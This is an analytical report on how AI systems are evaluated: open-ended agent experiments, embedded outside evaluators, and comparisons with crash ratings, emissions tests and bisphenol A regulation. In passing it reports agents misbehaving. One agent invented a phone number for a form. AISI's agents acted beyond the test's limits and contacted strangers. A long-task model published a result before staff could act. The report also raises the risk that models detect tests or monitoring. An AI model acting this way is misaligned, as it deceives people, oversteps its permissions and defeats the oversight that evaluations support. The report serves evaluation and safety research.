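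A pass-or-fail score would not have captured the agent's most interesting behaviour. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. While it waited for the review, it changed its working method unprompted and cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and submission.

One success shows that a task is possible but reveals little about reliability. If a model succeeds on its only attempt, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is just 5%, because a model that succeeds one time in twenty would have a 5% chance of producing that result. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and agree that such experiments cannot cleanly rank models. They consider the experiments most useful as early warnings, because something an agent can do once with help and a generous budget may soon become routine.

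They also told the agent they were testing it. This barely weakens a finding about capability, since the agent still had to publish the app. But it makes the invented phone number harder to interpret, because the agent knew the team would count avoidable requests for help against it.

Kapoor and colleagues want to standardise parts of this work. Almost every earlier open-world evaluation in their survey lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or a report of cost alongside capability. They recommend all of these, plus dry runs and live monitoring. Their recommendations mostly standardise reporting and leave examiners free to choose the task and follow what happens.

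### Evaluators inside the developers

Outside evaluators can follow a lead only as far as the developer lets them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that his company would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment.

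Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, made its case for such access on 29 September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an outsider who receives only the model cannot check whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

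Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced access for a team from METR and work with two other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four more arrangements.

| Developer | Evaluator | Work or access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with company equipment, office space and access to internal tools |
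| Anthropic | Accenture and SecureBio | Further evaluation, with Anthropic funding Accenture's part |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models subvert controls |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

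Evaluators' publication terms differ considerably between companies. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

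Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. The main reason to put evaluators inside a company is to let them follow unexpected leads, and the restrictions he and Von Arx describe would make that harder.

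The embedded teams do not seem to have published any findings by early December. The closest example is METR's earlier investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which Anthropic describes as separate from the September commitment. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company's August report that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That finding matters for safety decisions even though METR judged the risks low, because a company is supposed to prepare when it reaches an early-warning threshold. Public test scores alone would not have given outsiders METR's view of the internal evidence.

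### The case against relying on such evidence

METR's work also shows how much such evidence depends on the developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

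Money could also affect what evaluators look for. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access and tokens. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has publicly opposed such commercial ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Developers can influence standardised tests too, but outsiders can at least rerun a public benchmark.

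Open-ended findings are much harder to repeat. Nobody could recreate AISI's runs exactly, since the agents changed what was on the internet and the people they contacted now know about them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even a similar test run a year later would not be comparable, because agents could find more information online.

The findings also vary with the examiner's skill and time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The logs of one long task alone can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. A small team may still make useful discoveries, but a lack of findings about the parts it did not examine is not evidence of safety.

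Using several teams would help. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Anthropic concluded that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for evaluations. Two teams can also estimate how many kinds of failure they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 kinds and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the kinds the first team found, so if it also found half of all the kinds there are, the total is about 20 (12 × 10 / 6). Together the teams found 16, so about four remain.

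This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number is probably higher. The teams also need to agree on what counts as the same failure, which requires some standardisation.

Another objection is that the evidence may arrive after harm has begun. OpenAI's long-task model published its result before staff could act on the failure, and AISI's agents acted outside the test's limits over about three days. In AISI's most serious case, a stranger's caution prevented the harm. Limited access and live monitoring can reduce the damage, but some failures become visible only when they happen.

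Developers may not know how to respond even to a clear finding. A score above a pass mark can trigger a set response, but the right response to an invented phone number is less obvious. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team had some internal disagreements about Anthropic's progress, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI and AISI both stopped work after serious failures, but a company in a hurry could dismiss similar behaviour as minor.

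### Turning a failure into a fixed test

Developers can make an open-ended finding easier to act on by turning it into a fixed test. They reproduce the failure, write variations on it, fix the model or its safeguards, and run the test again. They can then reuse it on later models. OpenAI did this with its long-task model and again after the Hugging Face break-in, which led to one of the tests it gave GPT-6 Astra.

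Fixed conditions are useful here because a failure that occurs only some of the time may not recur in a retest, even if nothing has been fixed. An examiner can find a rare failure in one session, but confirming that it has gone takes many repeated tests. OpenAI notes that its replays did not always reproduce the misbehaviour, partly because of randomness. If a model originally misbehaved in 20% of independent replays, developers would need 14 clean ones before the chance of getting that result without any improvement fell below 5% (0.8^14 ≈ 0.044). If it misbehaved in 2%, they would need 149.

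As with any known test, the result can give false reassurance if the developer also trains the model on the test. OpenAI reports that improving on the tests it derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures. Developers could keep some of the variations out of training, as the International Network advises for tuning a protocol, and continue to monitor real use for failures that the variations do not cover.

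AISI also plans to change its protocol by controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring evaluations as they run, and checking that agents can solve the tasks by the intended route. These changes seem justified, because evaluators should not endanger strangers. But evaluators cannot observe how an agent treats real people if it cannot contact them, so AISI will need realistic simulations to keep learning about this behaviour.

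### Competition and dependence

Open-ended tests and fixed tests draw on the same limited staff, money and access. The phone app experiment took about eight hours of human work to set up, plus ten days and $1,000, to test one agent on one task. A developer with a small budget could use the same resources to run a large benchmark on several models.

But fixed tests and open-ended methods also depend on each other. METR's investigation of Anthropic used benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It also used interviews and informal polls, in which employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Without the benchmark trend, METR would have had to rely more on these personal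 estimates.

Open-ended work can also check the fixed tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit scoring. If Transluce finds a weakness, OpenAI can improve a test it will run on many later models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

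Apollo Research proposes a way to combine fixed and open-ended testing. A developer states its safety claims, and embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the questions of whether training encourages models to subvert their controls and whether models do so during internal use. Later teams could examine the same questions with different methods, which would make their conclusions easier to compare. However, evaluators might neglect a danger that the claims don't cover. METR has more room to look for such dangers because its agreement with OpenAI lets it set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

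## Fixed tests in car safety, vehicle emissions and chemical regulation

Car safety, vehicle emissions and chemical regulation show what happens when an industry relies on the same tests for decades, which AI evaluation is too new to show. Crash tests are particularly relevant because some people want an AI equivalent of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety.

### Crash ratings and deaths on the road

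Researchers have compared crash ratings with crash records to check whether cars that do well in the laboratory are safer on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, did this for the "small overlap" test it introduced in 2012. In this test, a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with the outer quarter of its front on the driver's side, as if it had clipped a tree or a pole.

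IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash from 2012 to 2020, adjusted for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics. Drivers of cars with a good rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor rating. The risk was 11% lower for cars rated acceptable and 5% lower for those rated marginal.

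The benefit is probably larger than 12% in the kind of crash the test imitates. American databases do not identify small overlap crashes, so the researchers used all frontal crashes. IIHS had earlier estimated that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars that did well in its older test. If a quarter of the deaths here also came from such crashes, and the cars differed only in how well they handled them, deaths in those crashes would be reduced by nearly half (0.12/0.25 = 48%). However, cars with good ratings may also have been safer in ways the adjustment did not cover, and IIHS was assessing its own test.

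There is similar evidence for Euro NCAP. According to the literature review in *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity*, Lie and Tingvall compared Euro NCAP ratings with injuries in two-vehicle crashes and found that the risk of severe or fatal injury differed significantly between ratings, but the risk of minor injury did not. Strandroth and colleagues found that pedestrians had less severe injuries when the car that hit them had a better pedestrian rating.

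### The untested side of the car

IIHS introduced the small overlap test because virtually every car was earning a good rating in its older frontal test, which involves 40% of the car's width, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. In the new test, only about 10% of cars earned a good rating at first, and 40% earned a poor one. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

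IIHS ran the new test only on the driver's side, because the passenger seat is often empty. In 2016 its engineers repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the provisional passenger-side ratings.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
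| Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the passenger-side crash, the RAV4's structure was pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side crash, and the door opened. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue were built differently on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but performed much worse on the passenger's side, so a visual inspection would have missed the problem in those two cars.

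Some of the differences had innocent explanations. The small ones for the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests, and the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side of any car. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if this let them improve more cars quickly. The study did not test older models, so it cannot show whether passengers lost protection or only gained less than drivers did.

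The engineers also ran the older test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Becky Mueller, who led the study, explained that many models are sold around the world, and that testers in countries that drive on the left run the older test on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had no similar reason to strengthen both sides. Small differences between testers' protocols can therefore protect people whom a single worldwide protocol would not cover.

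IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in October 2017. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reports that IIHS required a good or acceptable result for its top award for 2018. Ten midsize cars earned good ratings straight away, and by 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested had a good rating on both the driver and passenger sides. IIHS's 2023 study did not examine the passenger-side test, so its evidence of fewer deaths covers only drivers.

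### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

European regulators measure a car's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions in a laboratory. These emissions depend on how much fuel the car burns, so the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares the official figures with fuel use on the road. In 2017 it reported that real emissions were 9% above the official figures in 2001 and 42% above in 2016, according to Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures*.

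Official emissions from new cars fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. If real emissions were still about 42% above the official figure in 2017, they fell by only 9%, from about 185 grams (170 × 1.09) to 169 (119 × 1.42). The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* reports a consistent estimate from the ICCT, that the growing gap between official and real emissions had cancelled out about two-thirds of the improvement on paper.

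Much of the gap came from the way manufacturers ran the test. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2015) attributed more than half of it to flexibility in the laboratory procedure. About a tenth came from the spread of hybrids and of systems that switch off the engine when the car stops, because the test's driving pattern differs from everyday driving.

In September 2017 Europe began replacing the test with one that better represents ordinary driving. For cars in 2018, the gap between official and on-road emissions was 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024). The new gap soon grew to 14%, according to Clean Energy Wire (2024), as official emissions fell by 7.3% from 2018 to 2022 while on-road emissions fell by only 2.3%. The revision clearly helped, since 14% is much less than 42%, but manufacturers still had a reason to do well in the test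 rather than on the road.

According to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, the European carmakers' association replied that laboratory tests exist mainly to help customers compare cars, and that everyone understood fuel use on the road would differ. The association also said that fuel-meter data, available only since 2021, could not yet show a trend.

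The first point is reasonable if the gap is similar for every car, but a car with technology that suits the test would look better against its rivals than it should. Regulators also use the official figures to judge whether manufacturers have met emissions targets, which requires accurate levels as well as accurate rankings. On the second point, a newer ICCT study uses meter readings from about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023, which should be more reliable than reports from drivers who choose to record their fuel use.

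### Cars that recognised the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that some of its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted much more nitrogen oxide. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) helped to uncover the fraud, according to *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens*. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same low figures, because the software would have recognised it each time.

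Europe now also tests cars' pollutant emissions on the road. The car carries measuring equipment in ordinary traffic, where its software can't detect a test as easily, and its emissions must stay below a limit. In CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), the ICCT's Peter Mock called for on-road tests of fuel use and CO2 as well, and for a limit on the gap between official and real figures. He warned that even the new laboratory test had loopholes, and a few years later the gap began to widen again.

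### Good Laboratory Practice and bisphenol A

In chemical safety, the dispute is about how much weight regulators should give studies that follow standard rules. Companies often supply the toxicity studies for their own products, which gives them an opportunity to commit fraud. In the 1970s, a US government investigation of private laboratories led to criminal charges at Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) report in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that the company's fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States.

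The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in 1978, which require laboratories to write down their protocols, calibrate equipment, accept inspections and keep all their raw data. Separate test guidelines specify details such as which organs to examine. GLP resembles a rule that AI testers must keep full logs, while a test guideline is more like a shared set of tasks.

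Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in some plastics and food-can linings, and can act like the hormone oestrogen. Myers and colleagues objected that the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had relied mainly on two industry-funded GLP studies to declare it safe. The agencies gave much less weight to hundreds of academic studies, many of which reported harm at low doses.

Myers and colleagues mainly argued that GLP shows that a laboratory kept good records, but not that it chose a sensitive test. For example, one GLP study of BPA used a strain of rat that responded to a potent synthetic oestrogen only at more than 100 times the dose in contraceptive pills. Such an animal might well not respond to a weaker oestrogen. In two other studies, the positive control (a substance that researchers include because they expect it to have an effect) had no effect, which Myers and colleagues took as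 a sign that the experiments had failed.

Five industry associations replied in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009). They agreed that GLP should not be the only criterion for using a study, but thought GLP studies deserved more weight because regulators can inspect and reanalyse the raw data. Journal reviewers usually see only a summary.

Rochelle Tyl, who led some of the criticised studies, raised the problem of sample size in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl, 2009). She noted that an influential academic study had used six or seven male mice per group, whereas her own mouse study had used 28 of each sex. With seven animals per group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is at least about 1.6 standard deviations.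 With 28, they have the same chance of detecting a difference half that size. Larger studies had also failed to reproduce the academic result.

Larger groups of animals help only if the animals respond to the chemical and researchers examine the organs it affects. Tyl maintained that her mice did respond to oestrogen, and that the body inactivates more than 95% of a swallowed dose of BPA before it reaches the general circulation.

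The two sides agreed on some points. Myers and colleagues did not object to rules against fraud, and Becker and colleagues later denied wanting to exclude academic studies in advance. Tyl pointed out that nearly all the newer measurements in the guidelines had come from exploratory research. But a new measurement has to go through validation and public comment before it enters the guidelines. Myers and colleagues complained that better tests for hormone effects, which Congress had ordered in 1996 with a deadline of 2000, were still not in use in 2008.

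### An attempt to join the two kinds of study

In 2012 US agencies began CLARITY-BPA, a programme to combine the strengths of both approaches. FDA scientists ran a two-year guideline study that followed GLP. Fourteen university researchers studied other effects in animals from the same colony, without knowing which dose each animal had received. The rats received one of five doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, or a synthetic oestrogen as a positive control.

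The design dealt with one earlier objection, because female rats responded clearly to the higher dose of the synthetic oestrogen, 0.5 micrograms. Even so, the two groups disagreed about BPA. The FDA scientists found possible effects only at the highest dose, while many of the university researchers reported harm at low doses, often the lowest. NIEHS (2021), the US environmental health institute that funded the university work, reports that the participants had hoped to combine the results but could not reach a consensus. The final report summarises the studies separately.

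FDA scientists and university researchers disagreed about how to interpret an effect that appears at a low dose but not at higher ones. In the FDA study, for example, breast cancer rates in female rats rose at the lowest dose. The FDA scientists attributed this to chance because higher doses had no such effect. University researchers found changes in the mammary glands that also appeared only at low exposure, and many academics argue that hormones often act this way.

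Chance is a serious possible explanation for effects found in a study this large. If researchers compare five doses with a control on 100 measurements, at a 5% significance threshold, about 25 of the 500 comparisons will look significant even if the chemical does nothing. *Data integration, analysis, and interpretation of eight academic CLARITY-BPA studies* counters that different laboratories found effects of the lowest dose in several organs of the same animals. This makes error by a single laboratory less likely. But a chance difference between two groups of animals could also show up in several organs, so the findings are not fully independent.

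Each side has criticised the other's reading. Rogers (2021), in *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?*, notes that a pilot study found BPA in rats that should not have received any, which could have hidden real effects. Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025), in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, argue that even the effects at the highest dose were not harmful. Two of them work for a consultancy and the third for Covestro, a plastics manufacturer.

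John Bucher, who helped start the programme, concluded that guideline studies may miss some hazards from real exposure, especially for chemicals that affect hormones. The results fit this conclusion but do not prove it, because the disputed effects might not be real.

EFSA took a different approach in its 2023 review, for which it set a protocol in advance. According to *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023), the review included all guideline and non-guideline studies. EFSA then lowered its estimate of the safe daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. A regulator can therefore fix its procedure for weighing evidence and still admit more kinds of evidence.

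EFSA's decision depended on an increase in certain immune cells in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, questions whether this increase is harmful or relevant to people, and the European Medicines Agency has similar doubts. The medicines agency argued that BPA had not affected these cells in CLARITY, but *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* replies that nobody in the programme had measured them. The European Union banned BPA in materials that touch food from January 2025, with transition periods, while regulators in North America, Australia and Asia have concluded that current exposure from food poses no significant risk.

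### Why some tests were easier to correct

Crash testers had the best evidence of outcomes. Deaths soon appear in police records, and IIHS could see that people were still dying in cars that did well in its older test. Drivers can also measure their fuel use. If BPA causes disease, the disease may appear decades later and have many other possible causes, so the debate over BPA is largely about how to interpret studies of rats and mice.

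Good evidence of outcomes was not enough by itself to change regulators' decisions. The ICCT began studying the fuel gap in 2012, but Europe did not start replacing the test until 2017, and in 2024 the ICCT was still asking it to correct the official figures when judging manufacturers' progress. The road data were public, but they did not determine whether a manufacturer met its target. In the bisphenol A case, regulators had the academic studies but gave them little weight.

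IIHS could act faster because it owned the test and the award. It published the passenger-side results in June 2016 and was rating cars on that side 16 months later. A chemical regulator would struggle to move so quickly, partly because several laboratories have to check a new measurement before it enters a guideline. A hazard can go undetected during those checks, but they also keep unreliable measurements out of the guideline.

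These cases suggest that a fixed test is most useful when its owner monitors what happens when the products are used, can change the test and lets other evidence affect the decision. Three well-known cases cannot establish a general rule, and nobody knows how safe cars would have become without ratings.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI models change much faster than cars. IIHS published its estimate of the benefit to drivers 11 years after it introduced the test. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5 between February and July 2026. By the time anyone could gather years of outcomes for one model, most users would have moved on to another, which might fail in different ways. AI testers do have an advantage, because they can often change a test and rerun it within days.

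Models can also detect a test without anyone having designed them to. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, and investigators could look for that software. The closest equivalent to an on-road emissions test is monitoring a model while it is used for real tasks, but the model could detect the monitoring too.

Car safety tests differ most from AI safety evaluations in the record of outcomes available to check them against. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% difference in death rates between two equally large groups of drivers, researchers would need about 1,900 deaths. That figure is 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.88)², where 1.96 reflects the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 the 80% chance of detection. Road crashes cause enough deaths for this, but there is no comparable record of attacks using biological weapons made with AI help, and nobody should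 wait for one before deciding whether a test works.

Developers can use their records to count common failures, such as revealing private information, and compare the counts with test scores, much as IIHS compared crash ratings with deaths. The bisphenol A dispute is a closer parallel for rare disasters, because decision-makers have to rely on indirect evidence and will often disagree about how much weight to give it.

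## Which parts to fix, who should fix them and when

No organisation in AI evaluation can revise a shared test as freely as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety revised its crash tests. Developers, government institutes, standards bodies and independent testers could each set rules, and they disagree about whether it is too early to do so.

### The argument for setting standards now

1. Companies and governments already base decisions on evaluations.
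2. Without a standard, developers choose their own measures.
3. Standard-setters can revise a faulty standard later.

If all of this is true, an imperfect standard today is better than a good one that arrives after the important decisions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports the claim about decisions. It notes that regulations and company commitments require risk assessments, which determine whether developers can deploy systems costing billions of dollars.

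The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, objects that evaluations had little effect on releases. In his view, people learn to ignore alarming results that repeatedly have no consequences, so adding more tests without binding rules could make this worse. He wrote this when OpenAI's o1 was new, and OpenAI has since delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development because of test results. But his remedy is still useful. He wants evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, so that people can later check whether the warning was justified.

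There is good evidence that developers choose different measures. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed companies' reports in early 2025. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards on, although customers could remove them by training the model further. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it refused. Meta used a single sentence to disclose its tests of whether Llama 3.1 could help with weapons of mass destruction.

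However, testers also need freedom to invent better methods. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) support standards in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper on general-purpose AI, but warn that extra procedures could discourage new evaluators and make it harder for existing ones to experiment. This objection applies more strongly to a fixed set of tasks than to a reporting rule. For example, Anthropic could have disclosed how often its low-refusal model refused and still designed any test it liked.

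Paskov and colleagues propose an expert taskforce within the European Union's AI institutions that would update its standards about once a year, or sooner after an alert. Formal standards bodies are slower. Pistillo (2025) acknowledges in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to develop a standard. In that time, a developer may release many new models.

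Pistillo replies that developers could agree on a first version through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and leave standards bodies to refine it. A small consortium did this with SERT, a standard for server efficiency. The drawback is that developers would again be choosing the measures, though jointly.

### The argument for waiting

1. The science of measuring AI systems is immature.
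2. Standards are slow to change, so early mistakes last.
3. Developers will do only what the law requires, even if they would otherwise have done more.

Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* (2024) describes how a field becomes ready for standards. In a nascent field, researchers try out different procedures and define basic terms. As the field matures, companies, academics and policymakers informally agree on good practice. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence. It is "ready for law" only at this last stage, when tests are widely accepted and each result has well-defined consequences.

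Evaluation was far from this in 2024. Apollo Research cites a study in which small changes to prompt format shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Two years later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* still called AI evaluation "an emerging science and immature field". Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or societal standard.

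But Apollo Research's own comparison with aviation weakens the case for delay. Apollo dates aviation's mature phase from about 1960, when statistics began to support safety standards, yet the United States passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, while people were still working out basic norms. Lawmakers did not wait for the science to mature, although they may have had to limit early rules to what people understood.

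Different parts of AI safety also mature at different speeds. Apollo Research considers work on fairness and bias more advanced than tests of dangerous capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacles include poor standardisation and adoption. Most of the measures it lists are filters and detection tools, but some evaluations may also rest on mature science and be held back by poor standardisation and adoption.

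Whether slow revision matters depends on what the standard fixes. A rule that developers must report the number of attempts will probably be as useful in five years as it is now, but a set of hacking tasks could be saturated within months.

The fear that a legal minimum becomes a maximum is harder to assess. Paskov and colleagues come close to it when they warn that standards could create a false sense of security and reduce investment in other ways of managing risk. They present this as a possibility, not an observation. Carmakers' neglect of the untested passenger side suggests it can happen. But Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation in DeepSeek's report on its V3 model. A minimum would improve on that, even if more careful companies did a little less than before.

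### Which rules need strong evidence

Another problem with waiting is that the evidence that accumulates in the meantime may be biased. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that companies disclose information selectively and that researchers study some harms more because those harms are easier to measure. For example, openly prejudiced statements are relatively easy to find and remove from a language model, but subtler biases persist. Past experience can also mislead people about unprecedented failures, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

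If policymakers demand strong evidence before requiring any tests, they may never get evidence about the risks that are hardest to study. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing certain models. Process rules limit how they do it, for example by requiring them to document their tests. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they help reduce it.

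This reasoning supports early reporting rules and makes pass marks harder to justify until people know what the scores mean. It is a weaker argument for making a set of test questions compulsory. Casper and colleagues say that process rules often have no substantial downside, and that registering models, for example, only creates a little unnecessary paperwork. But a compulsory test takes up testers' time, and a bad one produces misleading scores, so it would need more evidence than a reporting rule, though perhaps less than a ban.

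### A standard for reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how developers report benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and some of the criteria are alternatives for different kinds of test.

| Group | What the report should include |
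|---|---|
| Threat | The danger and capability the test concerns, any results that would show or rule out that capability, and an example question and answer |
| Test design and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the team created and checked the marking criteria, and how people or models marked the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques used to bring out its ability |
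| Model's results | Typical or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How people performed and who they were, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, forecasts, the time allowed for review before release, and notable disagreements |

Such details can change what a score means. OpenAI tested o3 on ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, after changing the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who did not know about the change would compare the result with scores on an easier test. In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI did not say whether any staff disputed its conclusions. Following the criterion on disagreements would have filled that gap. STREAM does not yet cover cybersecurity, but McCaslin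 and colleagues think extending it would be fairly simple.

Developers can leave dangerous details out of the public report if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the criteria to recent reports and accepts such statements as meeting them. It also identifies the best published example for each criterion, for other developers to learn from.

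STREAM scores, like the social-impact reporting scores described earlier, do not measure the quality of the tests. They also cover only the tests in the report, so a developer could raise its average by leaving out a badly documented test, unless a separate rule required it to list every test it ran. Version 1 of STREAM does not cover red-teaming or uplift studies, although it includes preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

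Bowen and colleagues would add a requirement to test each model both with and without its safeguards. If a model with safeguards answers 5% of dangerous questions correctly, the score does not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or refuses to answer. If tests without safeguards reveal a dangerous ability, the developer might still offer the model through its own servers, where it can control access, but should not let people download it, because they could remove the safeguards.

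Reporting may be easier to agree on than restrictions. Casper and colleagues criticise an article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others said that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Bommasani later helped write the STREAM reporting standard.

### Where official evaluators agree

Government evaluators have agreed on more than the immaturity of the field might suggest. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from its members' meeting in San Diego and related work. Evaluators should:

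- specify the aim of a test before designing it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between testing a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, depending on the aim
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately in the report
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- report uncertainty and design tests with real-world use in mind
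- consider different languages and cultures

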